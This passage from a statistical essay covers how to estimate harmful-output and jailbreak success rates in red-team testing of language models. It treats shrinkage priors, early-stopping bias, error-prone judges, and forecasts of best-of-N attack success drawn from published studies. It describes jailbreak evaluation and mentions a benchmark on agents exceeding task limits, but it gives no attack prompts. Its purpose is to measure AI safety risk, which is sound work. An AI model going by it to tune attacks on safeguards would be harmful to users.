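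Using each attack once avoids the problem. If the tester draws the attacks at random from those that belong to the category, the count is binomial even when some attacks work far better than others. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model for test sets that already contain paraphrases. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups nearby prompts into clusters. It tries many possible numbers of clusters and gives more weight to the numbers that make the observed hits more probable. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and the overall rate is the plain average of the cluster rates.

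Llewellyn and colleagues took four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from the vulnerability scanner Garak and ran each set 25 times on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. They hid a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted their results from the rest. Methods that used clustering had an average error 4% to 73% lower than methods that ignored it. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

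Some of the change in the estimates comes from weighting rather than precision. A raw proportion counts every prompt equally, so a big family of paraphrases dominates it, while the clustered estimate counts each family once. On one prompt set, Mamba and Pythia had raw rates of 31% and 21%, which became 26% and 24% after clustering. Hand-labelled clusters gave 20% and 23%. The estimates therefore depend on how the prompts are clustered, and a tester has to decide whether prompts or families of prompts should count equally.

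The model would need a different prior for rare failures, because it gives every cluster a uniform prior, which pulls estimates of low rates upwards. When Llewellyn and colleagues put each prompt in its own cluster, that prior raised one estimate from 4% to 7%. Most of their success rates were between 20% and 70%, far above the rate in a category with zero or one hit. The natural replacement would be a beta prior fitted to all the clusters, as in the beta-binomial model.

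### Stopping at the first hit

Many testers leave a category as soon as they have a hit, since they have shown that the failure is possible. As noted earlier, this makes the raw proportion too high on average. It equals 1/N when the first hit comes on attempt N, so its average is

Σₖ (1/k) · p(1 − p)^(k−1) = −p ln p/(1 − p),

which is 4.7% for a true rate of 1%. The excess comes from lucky early hits, because a hit on the first attempt counts as 100% and one on the second as 50%. If the tester gives up after 20 clean attempts, the average is still 3.4%.

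The opposite habit causes the opposite bias. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts in every category and 80 more wherever there was a hit. At a true rate of 1%, the raw proportion now averages 0.35%, because the additional attempts dilute the lucky hits while the unlucky zeros stay as they are. Both cases follow from one formula. If n is the number of attempts and p̂ the raw proportion, the bias is

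−Cov(n, p̂)/E(n),

so it is negative when high estimates go with large samples. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* describes the same effect in a drug trial that enrols 13 patients and continues to 34 only if at least four respond.

A likelihood-based fit avoids this bias. The probability of N − 1 clean attempts followed by a hit is p(1 − p)^(N−1). If the tester had planned N attempts and got one hit, the binomial probability would be N · p(1 − p)^(N−1). The extra factor N doesn't involve p, so it cancels in Bayes's rule and doesn't affect which α and β make the counts most probable. With the prior fitted earlier, a hit on the first attempt gives an estimate of 6.1% instead of 100%, and a hit on the twentieth gives 3.1%.

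Moment matching lacks this protection because its formulas assume that n was fixed in advance. Suppose half the categories fail 1% of the time and half fail 20% of the time, and the tester stops at the first hit or after 20 attempts. The true average rate is 10.5%, but the raw proportions average 21.8%, and dividing all hits by all attempts gives about 5.1% because testing stops early in the categories with the 20% rate, so they contribute few attempts. Either figure would be a poor prior mean.

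Even the likelihood requires the tester to record every attempt, including those made while refining the attack, and to decide when to stop from the recorded results alone. If a tester spends longer on a category because of a suspicion that didn't come from those results, the number of attempts is itself evidence about the rate, and the model doesn't account for it.

A tester who wants an unbiased raw estimate can keep testing until reaching a set number of hits, r. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) traces this plan to Haldane in 1945. If r is at least two and N is the total number of attempts, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, however, two hits take 200 attempts on average.

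### When the judge is wrong

Judges can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. Suppose sensitivity is 90%, specificity is 99%, and the true failure rate is 0.1%. In 100,000 attempts there are 100 harmful responses, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 92% of the recorded hits are false.

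| True failure rate | Recorded rate | Share of recorded hits that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 4% |

For rare failures, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make the same point about moderation at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. At a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand produces about as many false detections as true ones.

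False alarms could account for most of the hits in the example with 23 hits in 2,000 attempts. Even if the model never produced a harmful output, a judge with 99% specificity would record about 20 hits, spread over about 18 of the 100 categories. The example had hits in 16 categories, and only the category with five hits would be hard to explain as false alarms.

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves for the true rate:

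true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the formula changes 1.15% to 0.17%. Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from those labels. If the specificity of 99% were estimated from 200 harmless responses, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the human labels rather than the 2,000 attempts. The formula also becomes unstable when its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

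The correction also doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines a judge of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, reports a batch with no recorded failures and concludes that no reweighting could recover the true rate. Human labels can at least be used to widen the upper limit. If a judge catches one harmful response in five and never raises a false alarm, 20 attempts with no flags are compatible with a true rate of up to about 70%, rather than 14%.

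Shrinkage can't remove an error that all the categories share. If every category has a true rate of 0.1%, the judge in the table records 1.1% in each of them, on average. The raw proportions scatter around 1.1%, and shrinkage pulls them closer to 1.1%. More categories would only make the estimates more consistently wrong. The error belongs in the model instead, where hits have the probability

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · p

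and the beta prior describes p. This works if the tester knows the error rates and they are the same in every category.

Red-team counts probably don't meet the models' assumptions. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 responses to 100 harmful requests, from four models under five attack methods. They compared four published judges with the human labels on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On responses to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

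People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most plain refusals. Those are easy to classify, so these accuracies don't estimate specificity in an ordinary test. But they show that a judge's error rates from one setting may not hold in another. Lee and colleagues' method allows the calibration set and the test to have different shares of harmful responses, but it requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Testers should therefore collect labels for the model and attacks they are using.

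Schwinn and colleagues also multiplied the reported success rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, this moved a method called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless one. A judge with 99% specificity has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

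Adding more judges may not help much. In the same study, panels of judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously but still contradicted the human labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that, in a language-understanding task, nine judges' errors were so correlated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Asking one judge repeatedly is worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

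When counts are sparse, a simpler remedy is for people to reread every recorded hit, which in the example means 23 responses. This removes the false hits, apart from the readers' own mistakes. Harmful responses that the judge missed remain uncounted, but at 90% sensitivity they lower the estimated rate by only a tenth. Software can settle some cases without a judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, verifies some violations mechanically and uses the judge only for the rest. Because its judge flags too many violations, it also reports a corrected rate, but only as a check on the main result.

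### The attacks that testers choose

Even an accurate failure rate describes only the attacks in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the prompts must represent a stated distribution of harmful goals for the rate to apply more widely. Few testers draw prompts at random, though. They write prompts they think will work, and often build new ones around weaknesses they have already found.

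Measuring ordinary use requires a different design from red-teaming. Dobi and colleagues sample from everything that Pinterest's users viewed on a given day. They oversample risky items, but they know each item's probability of selection and weight the item by the inverse of that probability, so the result estimates the share of views that broke a policy. A red-team prompt has no known probability of selection, so no weighting can turn red-team results into a rate for ordinary users, whether the estimate is a raw proportion or a shrunken one.

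Chosen attacks can still be useful because they can reveal a weakness efficiently, even while giving almost no information about how often users will meet it. Kaur considers a campaign that succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a high-risk one. A fixed set of prompts with harmful-output rates of 0.1% for high-risk models and 0.05% for acceptable ones would need about 4,400 attempts without a harmful output to provide the same evidence.

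Selection also affects a category's shrunken estimate, but not its raw proportion, because the prior describes whatever categories the tester included. Suppose a developer adds 100 categories in which the model is very unlikely to fail, makes 20 attempts in each and gets no hits. Refitting the prior by moments lowers the estimate for each of the 84 original clean categories from 0.56% to 0.27%, even without new attempts in any of them. The lower estimate is right if the new categories are comparable with the old ones, but too low if the developer added them because they were easy for the model. Which is the case can't be determined from the counts alone.

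## Has shrinkage reduced error in language-model evaluations?

Real tests break some of the assumptions behind shrinkage, so we can't tell from theory alone whether it makes estimates more accurate in practice. Checking this requires groups whose true rates are known, at least approximately. Red-team tests seldom provide them, but large question-answering benchmarks do. A researcher can estimate a model's accuracy on each topic from a few questions, then compare the estimates with its accuracy on the full set. Most of the evidence therefore concerns right and wrong answers rather than harmful outputs.

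### Small samples from large benchmarks

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of this kind. It tested four small open models, including Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B, on twelve multiple-choice datasets. Each group was one model paired with one topic, so each dataset had from 40 to more than 200 groups.

Their estimator assumes normally distributed noise, as Efron and Morris did for the baseball players. Write Z for a group's raw accuracy, σ² for the estimated sampling variance of Z, and f for the accuracy that a regression predicts for the group. The estimate is

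[A/(σ² + A)] · Z + [σ²/(σ² + A)] · f.

Here A is the average squared distance between the true accuracies and the predictions. Fogliato and colleagues estimate it by averaging (Z − f)² − σ² over the groups, and set it to zero if the result is negative. They fit the regression on half of the groups and use it to predict the other half, then swap the halves, so a group's own result is never used to predict its accuracy. Both f and A, and therefore the prior, are estimated from the evaluation data.

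They drew 1,000 random subsamples from each dataset and treated the accuracy on the full dataset as the truth. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower than the raw averages and 20% lower than the regression alone. In another experiment, they gave every group the same number of questions. The table shows each method's error as a fraction of the raw average's error, taking the median over datasets.

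| Questions per group | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

At ten questions per group, shrinkage was worth about two additional questions, since raw averages would need 10/0.81, or about 12, to be as accurate. The regression alone fell behind as the groups grew because more questions make the raw average more precise but leave much of the regression's bias in place. (The rows don't cover exactly the same groups, because Fogliato and colleagues dropped any group with fewer than four times as many questions as the sample.)

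The regression used the text of the questions, the models' confidence in their answers, and the identity of the model and the task. Removing the model's identity or its confidence worsened the estimates most, while removing the text made little difference. In effect, the regression predicted roughly one accuracy per model, and the estimator shrank each topic's estimate towards it, much as a beta-binomial model with a single prior mean does. Evaluating the four models separately reduced the gain only slightly, which is encouraging for a red-teamer who has only one model to test.

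On the BIG-bench tasks that require a model to write its answer, shrinkage increased the mean squared error from 0.0010 for the raw average to 0.0016 for the empirical Bayes estimate. Most BIG-bench groups are large, so the raw averages were already accurate to about three percentage points, while the regression's predictions were off by about 14 points. The estimator should have given those predictions almost no weight, but evidently it gave them more. On two other datasets with written answers, shrinkage reduced error by 21% (TriviaQA) and by more than half (SQuAD2.0).

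### Intervals that are right on average

Fogliato and colleagues also calculated 95% intervals, using Armstrong and colleagues' 2022 method. These were on average 20% narrower than the intervals for the raw averages. On most datasets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, slightly below the intended 95%.

An ordinary 95% interval should contain each group's true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The empirical Bayes intervals are designed to reach 95% only on average over all groups. With 100 categories, a method could meet that average by always covering the true rate in 95 of them and never in the other five. Those five would probably include the categories with the highest failure rates, because shrinkage moves their estimates furthest from the truth. Fogliato and colleagues warn against using these intervals to test claims about individual groups. They also point out that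 anyone interested in only a few groups shouldn't minimise the average error over all of them.

The method assumes that the true rates lie equally far from their predictions, on average, whatever the group's features and sampling variance, though it doesn't require the rates to follow a normal distribution. That assumption is hard to believe for rare failures. If a category's predicted rate is 0.1%, its true rate can't be more than 0.1 percentage points below the prediction, whereas a true rate predicted to be 20% can be far above or below it.

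### Why the normal formula fails on rare hits

A more basic problem is estimating the sampling variance σ². For accuracy, the usual choice is the plug-in estimate Z(1 − Z)/n. With no hits, this is zero, as it is in the usual error bars. The weight on the prediction, σ²/(σ² + A), is then also zero, so the estimate stays at 0% and the interval has no width. The formula therefore fails to correct the raw proportion where it most needs correcting.

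It also shrinks estimates too much in other cases. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 100 categories with 20 attempts each, using the overall rate of 1.15% as the prediction for every category.

| Hits in 20 attempts | Raw proportion | Normal formula, plug-in variance | Normal formula, shared variance | Beta-binomial, by moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.60% | 0.56% |
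| 1 | 5% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.2% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Average over all 100 categories | 1.15% | 0.32% | 1.15% | 1.15% |

With the plug-in variance, the estimate for the worst category drops from 25% to 2.5%, and the average over all categories falls to less than a third of the observed rate. This happens because Z(1 − Z) grows with the number of hits, up to a rate of one half, so the formula assigns zero variance to a category with no hits and the largest variance to a category with five. Categories with hits therefore move down towards 1.15%, while those with no hits stay at zero.

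The beta-binomial model avoids this because its weight on the raw proportion, n/(n + α + β), doesn't depend on the number of hits. All categories with 20 attempts get the same weight of 0.51. The normal formula can be fixed by calculating one variance from the overall rate, 0.0115 × 0.9885/20, and using it for every category. As the table shows, this brings its estimates close to those of the beta-binomial. So nearly all of the problem here comes from estimating each category's variance from its own few hits, rather than from the normal approximation itself.

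Multiple-choice tests seldom run into this problem at the low end, because a model that guesses among four options gets ten questions in a row wrong only 6% of the time. Very easy topics can cause the same problem when every answer is right. In the red-team example, by contrast, most categories have no hits. A tester who copied the formula from an accuracy benchmark to a red-team report might not notice the difference.

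### Small groups defined by several features

Sometimes the groups are combinations of features. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) examined whether AI systems work equally well for people of different sex, age and ethnicity. They studied the error rates of commercial speech recognition and a system that predicted which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The diabetes evaluation data covered 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

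Their method predicts each group's rate from its features,

θ₀ + θ · φₐ,

where φₐ lists the features of group a, including one for its exact combination of sex, age and ethnicity. Fitting a separate coefficient to every combination would reproduce the raw averages. To prevent this, the method penalises large coefficients. As Fogliato and colleagues describe it, the fit minimises

Σₐ (1/σₐ²) · (θ₀ + θ · φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|,

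where Zₐ is the raw average of group a and σₐ² its variance. When λ is close to zero the estimates approach the raw averages, and when it is very large all groups get the same estimate. In between, the estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 borrows from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. A red-teamer could treat the type of harm, the language and the style of attack in the same way.

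Structured regression has no explicit prior, but λ has the same role, and Fogliato and colleagues choose it from the data by cross-validation. Herlihy and colleagues report that their estimates were considerably more accurate than raw averages, especially in small groups, and could also beat James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimates. On Fogliato and colleagues' language-model benchmarks, structured regression averaged 68% of the raw average's error when group sizes varied, and 73% when every group had 20 questions. The gains differed widely between datasets. Empirical Bayes did better than structured regression on almost all of them, but the overall difference was small enough that Fogliato and colleagues recommend whichever method is easier to implement.

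When failures are rare, the weights 1/σₐ² need the same correction as the normal formula, because the plug-in variance is zero for a group without hits, which would give that group infinite weight. Herlihy and colleagues use a variance pooled across groups when they calculate intervals for the raw averages. Using a pooled variance in the fit would avoid the problem.

### Priors that the analyst fixes

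The study closest to red-teaming does not pool results across requests. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to GPT-4o-mini many times each. They gave each request its own beta prior, fixed in advance with α = β = 0.5. They then asked how many requests the model refuses more than 95% of the time. The raw proportions, calculated from at least 100 responses per request, gave a count of 95.

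With few responses, the estimates depended mostly on the prior. Kher and colleagues repeated the analysis with five priors, from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which favours rates near 0 and 1. After five responses per request, the average error in the estimated number of requests differed by 60 between the best and the worst prior. If the model refuses five times out of five, the probability that its refusal rate is above 95% is 26% under Beta(1, 1) and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). Across 95 such requests, that difference adds up to about 60, which accounts for the gap. On a benchmark of 27 web-search questions, where success rates were less extreme, the error varied by about three questions across the same five priors.

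This is a good reason to estimate the prior from all the requests instead of choosing it, but Kher and colleagues leave that to future work. An estimated prior could still shrink the highest failure rates too much. In their data, the model refused most requests almost every time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. For a request like that, the prior from the example with 100 categories would turn five harmful responses in five attempts into an estimated failure rate of 22%. A prior fitted to these requests would be wider and shrink the estimate less, but only if the sample included enough requests that the model rarely refused.

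Kher and colleagues tested how to allocate attempts among requests. Their method sends the next attempt to the request expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On the web-search questions, it needed 40% to 67% fewer attempts than testing all questions equally. On JailbreakBench, it needed 54% to 84% fewer at thresholds of 80% or lower, but no fewer at the 95% threshold, because nearly all the requests looked alike. These savings measure how quickly the estimate approaches the one the same model would give with all the data. When they instead compared the estimates with a count based on raw proportions, the advantage on web search nearly vanished. After an average of ten attempts per question, equal testing had 1.1 times the error of the new method by this measure, compared with 3.4 times by the original one.

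### HiBayES and partly fitted priors

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its approach lies between fitting the prior and fixing it, because it estimates how much rates vary between groups, but the analyst first supplies a prior for that variation. They recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

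One demonstration estimated the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The log-odds of success in each domain came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and σ had a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. This prior implies that the domains have nearly the same accuracy. With thousands of answers, the prior had little effect, and the estimates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, close to the raw averages.

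The prior would have a much stronger effect with sparse counts. In the example with 100 categories, the counts suggest that σ is about 1.3, or 13 times the prior's scale. But 23 hits are too few to outweigh the prior, so the model would estimate a rate close to 1.15% for every category, even the one with five hits. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to simulate data from the prior before fitting the model, which should reveal such a mismatch.

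Another of their demonstrations used 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, by four models at various levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. Here the sum α + β had its own prior with a mean of 10, which is less restrictive. A beta-binomial model had better estimated accuracy on new data than a binomial model. This is evidence that a beta-binomial describes such counts well, but not that its estimates for single tasks are closer to the truth, since none of the demonstrations compares estimates with known rates. Shrinkage can't do much for tasks like these, because when nearly all success rates are 0 or 1, the fitted α + β is small and the estimates stay near the raw proportions.

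*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper that uses the same software, compares such models with ordinary intervals and two forms of the bootstrap. It reports less biased estimates on question-answering benchmarks. On an agentic benchmark, the estimated effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than under a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This stability doesn't establish accuracy, because a strong prior can keep all the estimates near the wrong value. For a model's overall accuracy, the US standards agency NIST found that mixed models, which belong to the same family, gave similar estimates to simpler averages but measured the uncertainty more efficiently. This agrees with the theory that shrinkage improves estimates for single groups but not the overall rate.

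### When the pooled quantities are not alike

Shrinkage barely improved a language model's forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 estimated the probability of future events, such as a candidate winning an election by at least 1%. For each of 1,587 questions, the researchers also generated related ones, including the opposite event and stricter or looser versions of the original. They then shrank each forecast towards the average of its cluster of about seven questions, estimating the noise from ten repeated forecasts per question.

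The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. James–Stein shrinkage lowered the score by 0.88%. A version that allowed the amount of noise to vary between questions lowered it by 1.64%, and applying James–Stein to the log-odds made it 2.31% worse. Averaging the ten repeated forecasts lowered it by 6.57%, so the forecasts contained a good deal of noise that shrinkage could have removed, but the best version of shrinkage achieved only a quarter of the gain from averaging.

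The choice of clusters probably explains much of this. An event and its opposite are closely related logically, but their probabilities add up to one, so if one is likely, the other is unlikely. Shrinking both towards their average pulls them towards 50%, whatever the evidence. Pooling helps when rates are similar in size, and logically related events can have very different rates. The same problem could arise in red-teaming if a tester grouped harmless and harmful versions of the same request. Yuan and colleagues shrank a model's stated probabilities, not counts of hits, so their result is only indirectly relevant to failure rates.

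### From ordinary rates to rates below 1%

The accuracy benchmarks give fairly good evidence that pooling reduces average error when there are many groups and the prior is estimated from the data, but they are a poor guide to the size of the reduction for rare failures. Under the beta-binomial model with a known prior, the error ratio is n/(n + α + β), so a ratio of 0.84 at 20 questions implies α + β of about 4. In the red-team example, α + β was about 19 and the ratio was 0.51. Pooling could therefore reduce error more for rare failures than for ordinary accuracies, because failure rates may differ less between groups relative to the noise in the counts.

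But the prior is also harder to estimate from sparse red-team counts. A benchmark with an accuracy of 50% gives about 1,000 right answers in 2,000 attempts, whereas the red-team example has only 23 hits. When Fogliato and colleagues applied their method to tabular prediction tasks, the regression alone beat empirical Bayes on two datasets with fewer than ten groups. They suggest that there were too few groups to fit the regression and A well. Both methods still beat the raw averages. A hundred categories with almost no hits may not provide much more information about the prior than ten groups with many right and wrong answers.

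An average error can also hide large errors at low rates. For the same number of attempts, the sampling variance at a rate of 50% is about 25 times that at 1%, so an average over groups of both kinds mostly reflects how well a method estimates the moderate rates. A method could double the error for the low rates and still have a lower average error. Fogliato and colleagues report errors separately for small and large groups, but not for groups with low and high accuracy.

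Repeating the experiment with rare failures would take far more data. If the full dataset contained 200 attempts per category, the reference value for a category with a true rate of 1% would have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. With 10,000 attempts per category, the standard deviation would be 0.1 points.

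## Can rates fitted to few attempts predict failures over many?

Some datasets have 10,000 attempts per request, but researchers collected them to predict ASR@N, the share of requests that yield at least one hit in N attempts. Measuring ASR@1000 on 159 requests takes 159,000 attempts for each combination of model and attack method. Several groups have tried to predict it from far fewer. Their unit is usually a single harmful request, which replaces the category in the beta-binomial model.

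### Plugging in estimated rates

If N is no larger than the number of attempts n already made on each request, no prediction is necessary. For a request with x hits,

1 − C(n − x, N)/C(n, N)

is the chance that N attempts picked at random from the n include a hit, and its average over requests is an unbiased estimate of ASR@N. For larger N, the obvious method is to put each request's raw proportion into 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ and average the results. But a request with no hits then contributes zero, however large N is. A request with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of showing no hits in 100 attempts, though it is practically certain to yield one in 1,000.

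Requests with hits don't make up for this. Each additional percentage point of p adds less to 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ than the one before, so overestimating p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Because the raw proportion is right on average, the result is too low on average.

Shrinking the rates first and then plugging them in causes the opposite error. The table uses the beta prior fitted by moments and the earlier example of 100 categories with 20 attempts each, where 16 categories had at least one hit.

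| Attempts per category | Categories with a hit, from raw proportions | From posterior means | From the whole beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| 100 | 16 | 52 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 100 | 59 |

The posterior mean for a clean category is 0.56%, an average over many categories with rates near zero and a few with rates of several percent. According to the same prior, about half of the clean categories would stay clean for another 1,000 attempts, whereas a hit would be almost certain in a category whose rate was exactly 0.56%. So the posterior mean forecasts ASR@N poorly, even though it is the best estimate of a category's rate if the prior is right.

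Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, ran into the same problem with mathematics questions. They predicted each question's chance of a correct answer from its text, then plugged the predictions into the formula. With a limit of 512 tokens per answer, this implied that ten attempts would solve 90% of the questions, while the actual figure was 51%. Letting the true rates vary around the predictions, with a beta distribution, brought the forecast to 52%. (The correction also adjusted the average prediction, so the added variation may not deserve all the credit.)

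### Averaging over the prior

To get ASR@N from a beta prior, we average the chance of N clean attempts over all possible rates:

∫ (1 − p)ᴺ · p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β) dp = B(α, β + N)/B(α, β).

Subtracting this from one and writing out the beta functions gives

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α).

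Each tenfold increase in N therefore multiplies the share of requests that are still clean by 10^(−α). With the example's α of 0.22, 60% of the requests that are clean before each increase remain clean after it.

The exponent α comes from the prior's shape near zero. After N attempts, requests with rates far above 1/N have almost certainly produced a harmful output, and those with rates far below 1/N almost certainly haven't. The share of requests with no harmful output is roughly the share with rates below 1/N. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), so the area under it up to 1/N is proportional to N^(−α).

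This is a weak point when there are only 20 attempts per category, because the counts determine α mostly through the larger rates, and the beta formula then extends the curve towards zero. As a result, fewer hits can raise the forecast. If the category with five hits had shown only two, the average rate would fall from 1.15% to 1%, but the number of categories expected to fail within 1,000 attempts would rise from 59 to 88. Less variation in the counts makes the fitted rates cluster around 1%, which leaves few categories near zero. A different family of priors can change the forecast just as much. The zero-inflated binomial predicted that 19 categories would fail.

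### Testing the formula on 12 combinations

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach, which they call SABER, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For each of the 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, they made 10,000 attempts per request and treated the resulting ASR@1000 as the true value. They then fitted the beta prior by maximum likelihood to 100 randomly chosen attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000 from the fit.

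Their preferred version starts from the observed ASR@n and uses only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

This follows from dividing the large-N formula at N by the same formula at n, which cancels the constant. It assumes that n is large compared with β. In the 100-category example, where n is 20 and β is 19, it predicts 65 categories instead of 59. Feng and colleagues give a correction that adds β + (α − 1)/2 to both n and N, which brings the prediction back to 59.

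Over the 12 combinations, SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for raw proportions. Both figures appear in the abstract and the results table, and they match the averages of the table's rows. However, the introduction gives 1.25 for SABER in one sentence, and a later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting.

Raw proportions are easy to beat here. With 100 attempts, even a single hit gives a raw proportion of 1%, which the formula turns into a 99.996% chance of a hit in 1,000 attempts. The raw forecast of ASR@1000 is therefore almost exactly the share of requests that had already yielded a hit after 100, and any method that predicted a sensible amount of further growth would have done better. Still, SABER's errors were mostly below 2.5 points across combinations that grew at very different speeds, with fitted values of α from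 0.15 to 1.44.

This test did not involve rare failures, though. True ASR@1000 lay between 72% and 100%, and in one combination both methods correctly predicted 100%. The fitted priors imply average single-attempt rates of 3% to 68%. Even at 3%, 100 attempts on each of 159 requests would produce about 500 hits, compared with 23 in the 100-category example. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety estimate than overestimating.

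Feng and colleagues checked the beta assumption by comparing the observed counts with counts simulated from the fitted model, and with a chi-squared test. Nine combinations passed at the 5% level, one was marginal and two failed. They attributed the three exceptions to borderline p-values or to too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. The two failures had prediction errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points, while the marginal case had the largest error (a forecast of 82.5% against a true 88.6%). As with the 100 categories, a good fit gives little information about the smallest rates.

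An extra group at zero is an obvious remedy for too many rates near zero. If a share π of requests can never fail, the forecast becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · [1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)],

which levels off at 1 − π instead of rising towards 100%. Feng and colleagues derive this version and mention that a similar group could represent requests that always succeed, but they report no forecasts from either.

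The choice of judge may affect the estimate more than the choice of formula. With one attack method on Llama-3.1-8B, true ASR@1000 was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other, a wider gap than any of SABER's errors. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an even wider gap for unmodified requests repeated many times. A check for refusal phrases recorded success on 100% of the requests, a language-model judge on 50%, and an informal manual review on about 42%. SABER predicts the success rate that the judge will record, including false positives, which accumulate over repeated attempts.

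### More requests or more attempts?

Feng and colleagues also asked whether, for a fixed total number of attempts, it is better to test many requests a few times or a few requests many times. They derived the approximate variance of the fitted α and checked it by simulation. With 10,000 attempts in total and a true prior of α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests, and the estimate of β with about five attempts per request. Beyond those numbers, another attempt on the same request adds less information about how rates vary than an attempt on a new request would.

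On the real data, the choice made little difference.

| Requests | Attempts per request | Total attempts | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 2.27 |
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 2.19 |
| 159 | 50 | 7,950 | 2.15 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.46 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 2.98 |
| 159 | 5 | 795 | 3.42 |

Feng and colleagues label the two groups of rows as about 80,000 and 8,000 attempts, which is ten times the number of requests multiplied by the attempts per request. Cutting the total tenfold raised the error by only about one percentage point, which is encouraging for testers with small budgets. But five attempts per request are informative when a typical request succeeds one time in five. At a 1% rate, 95% of requests would have no successes in five attempts, and the best number of attempts per request would probably be higher.

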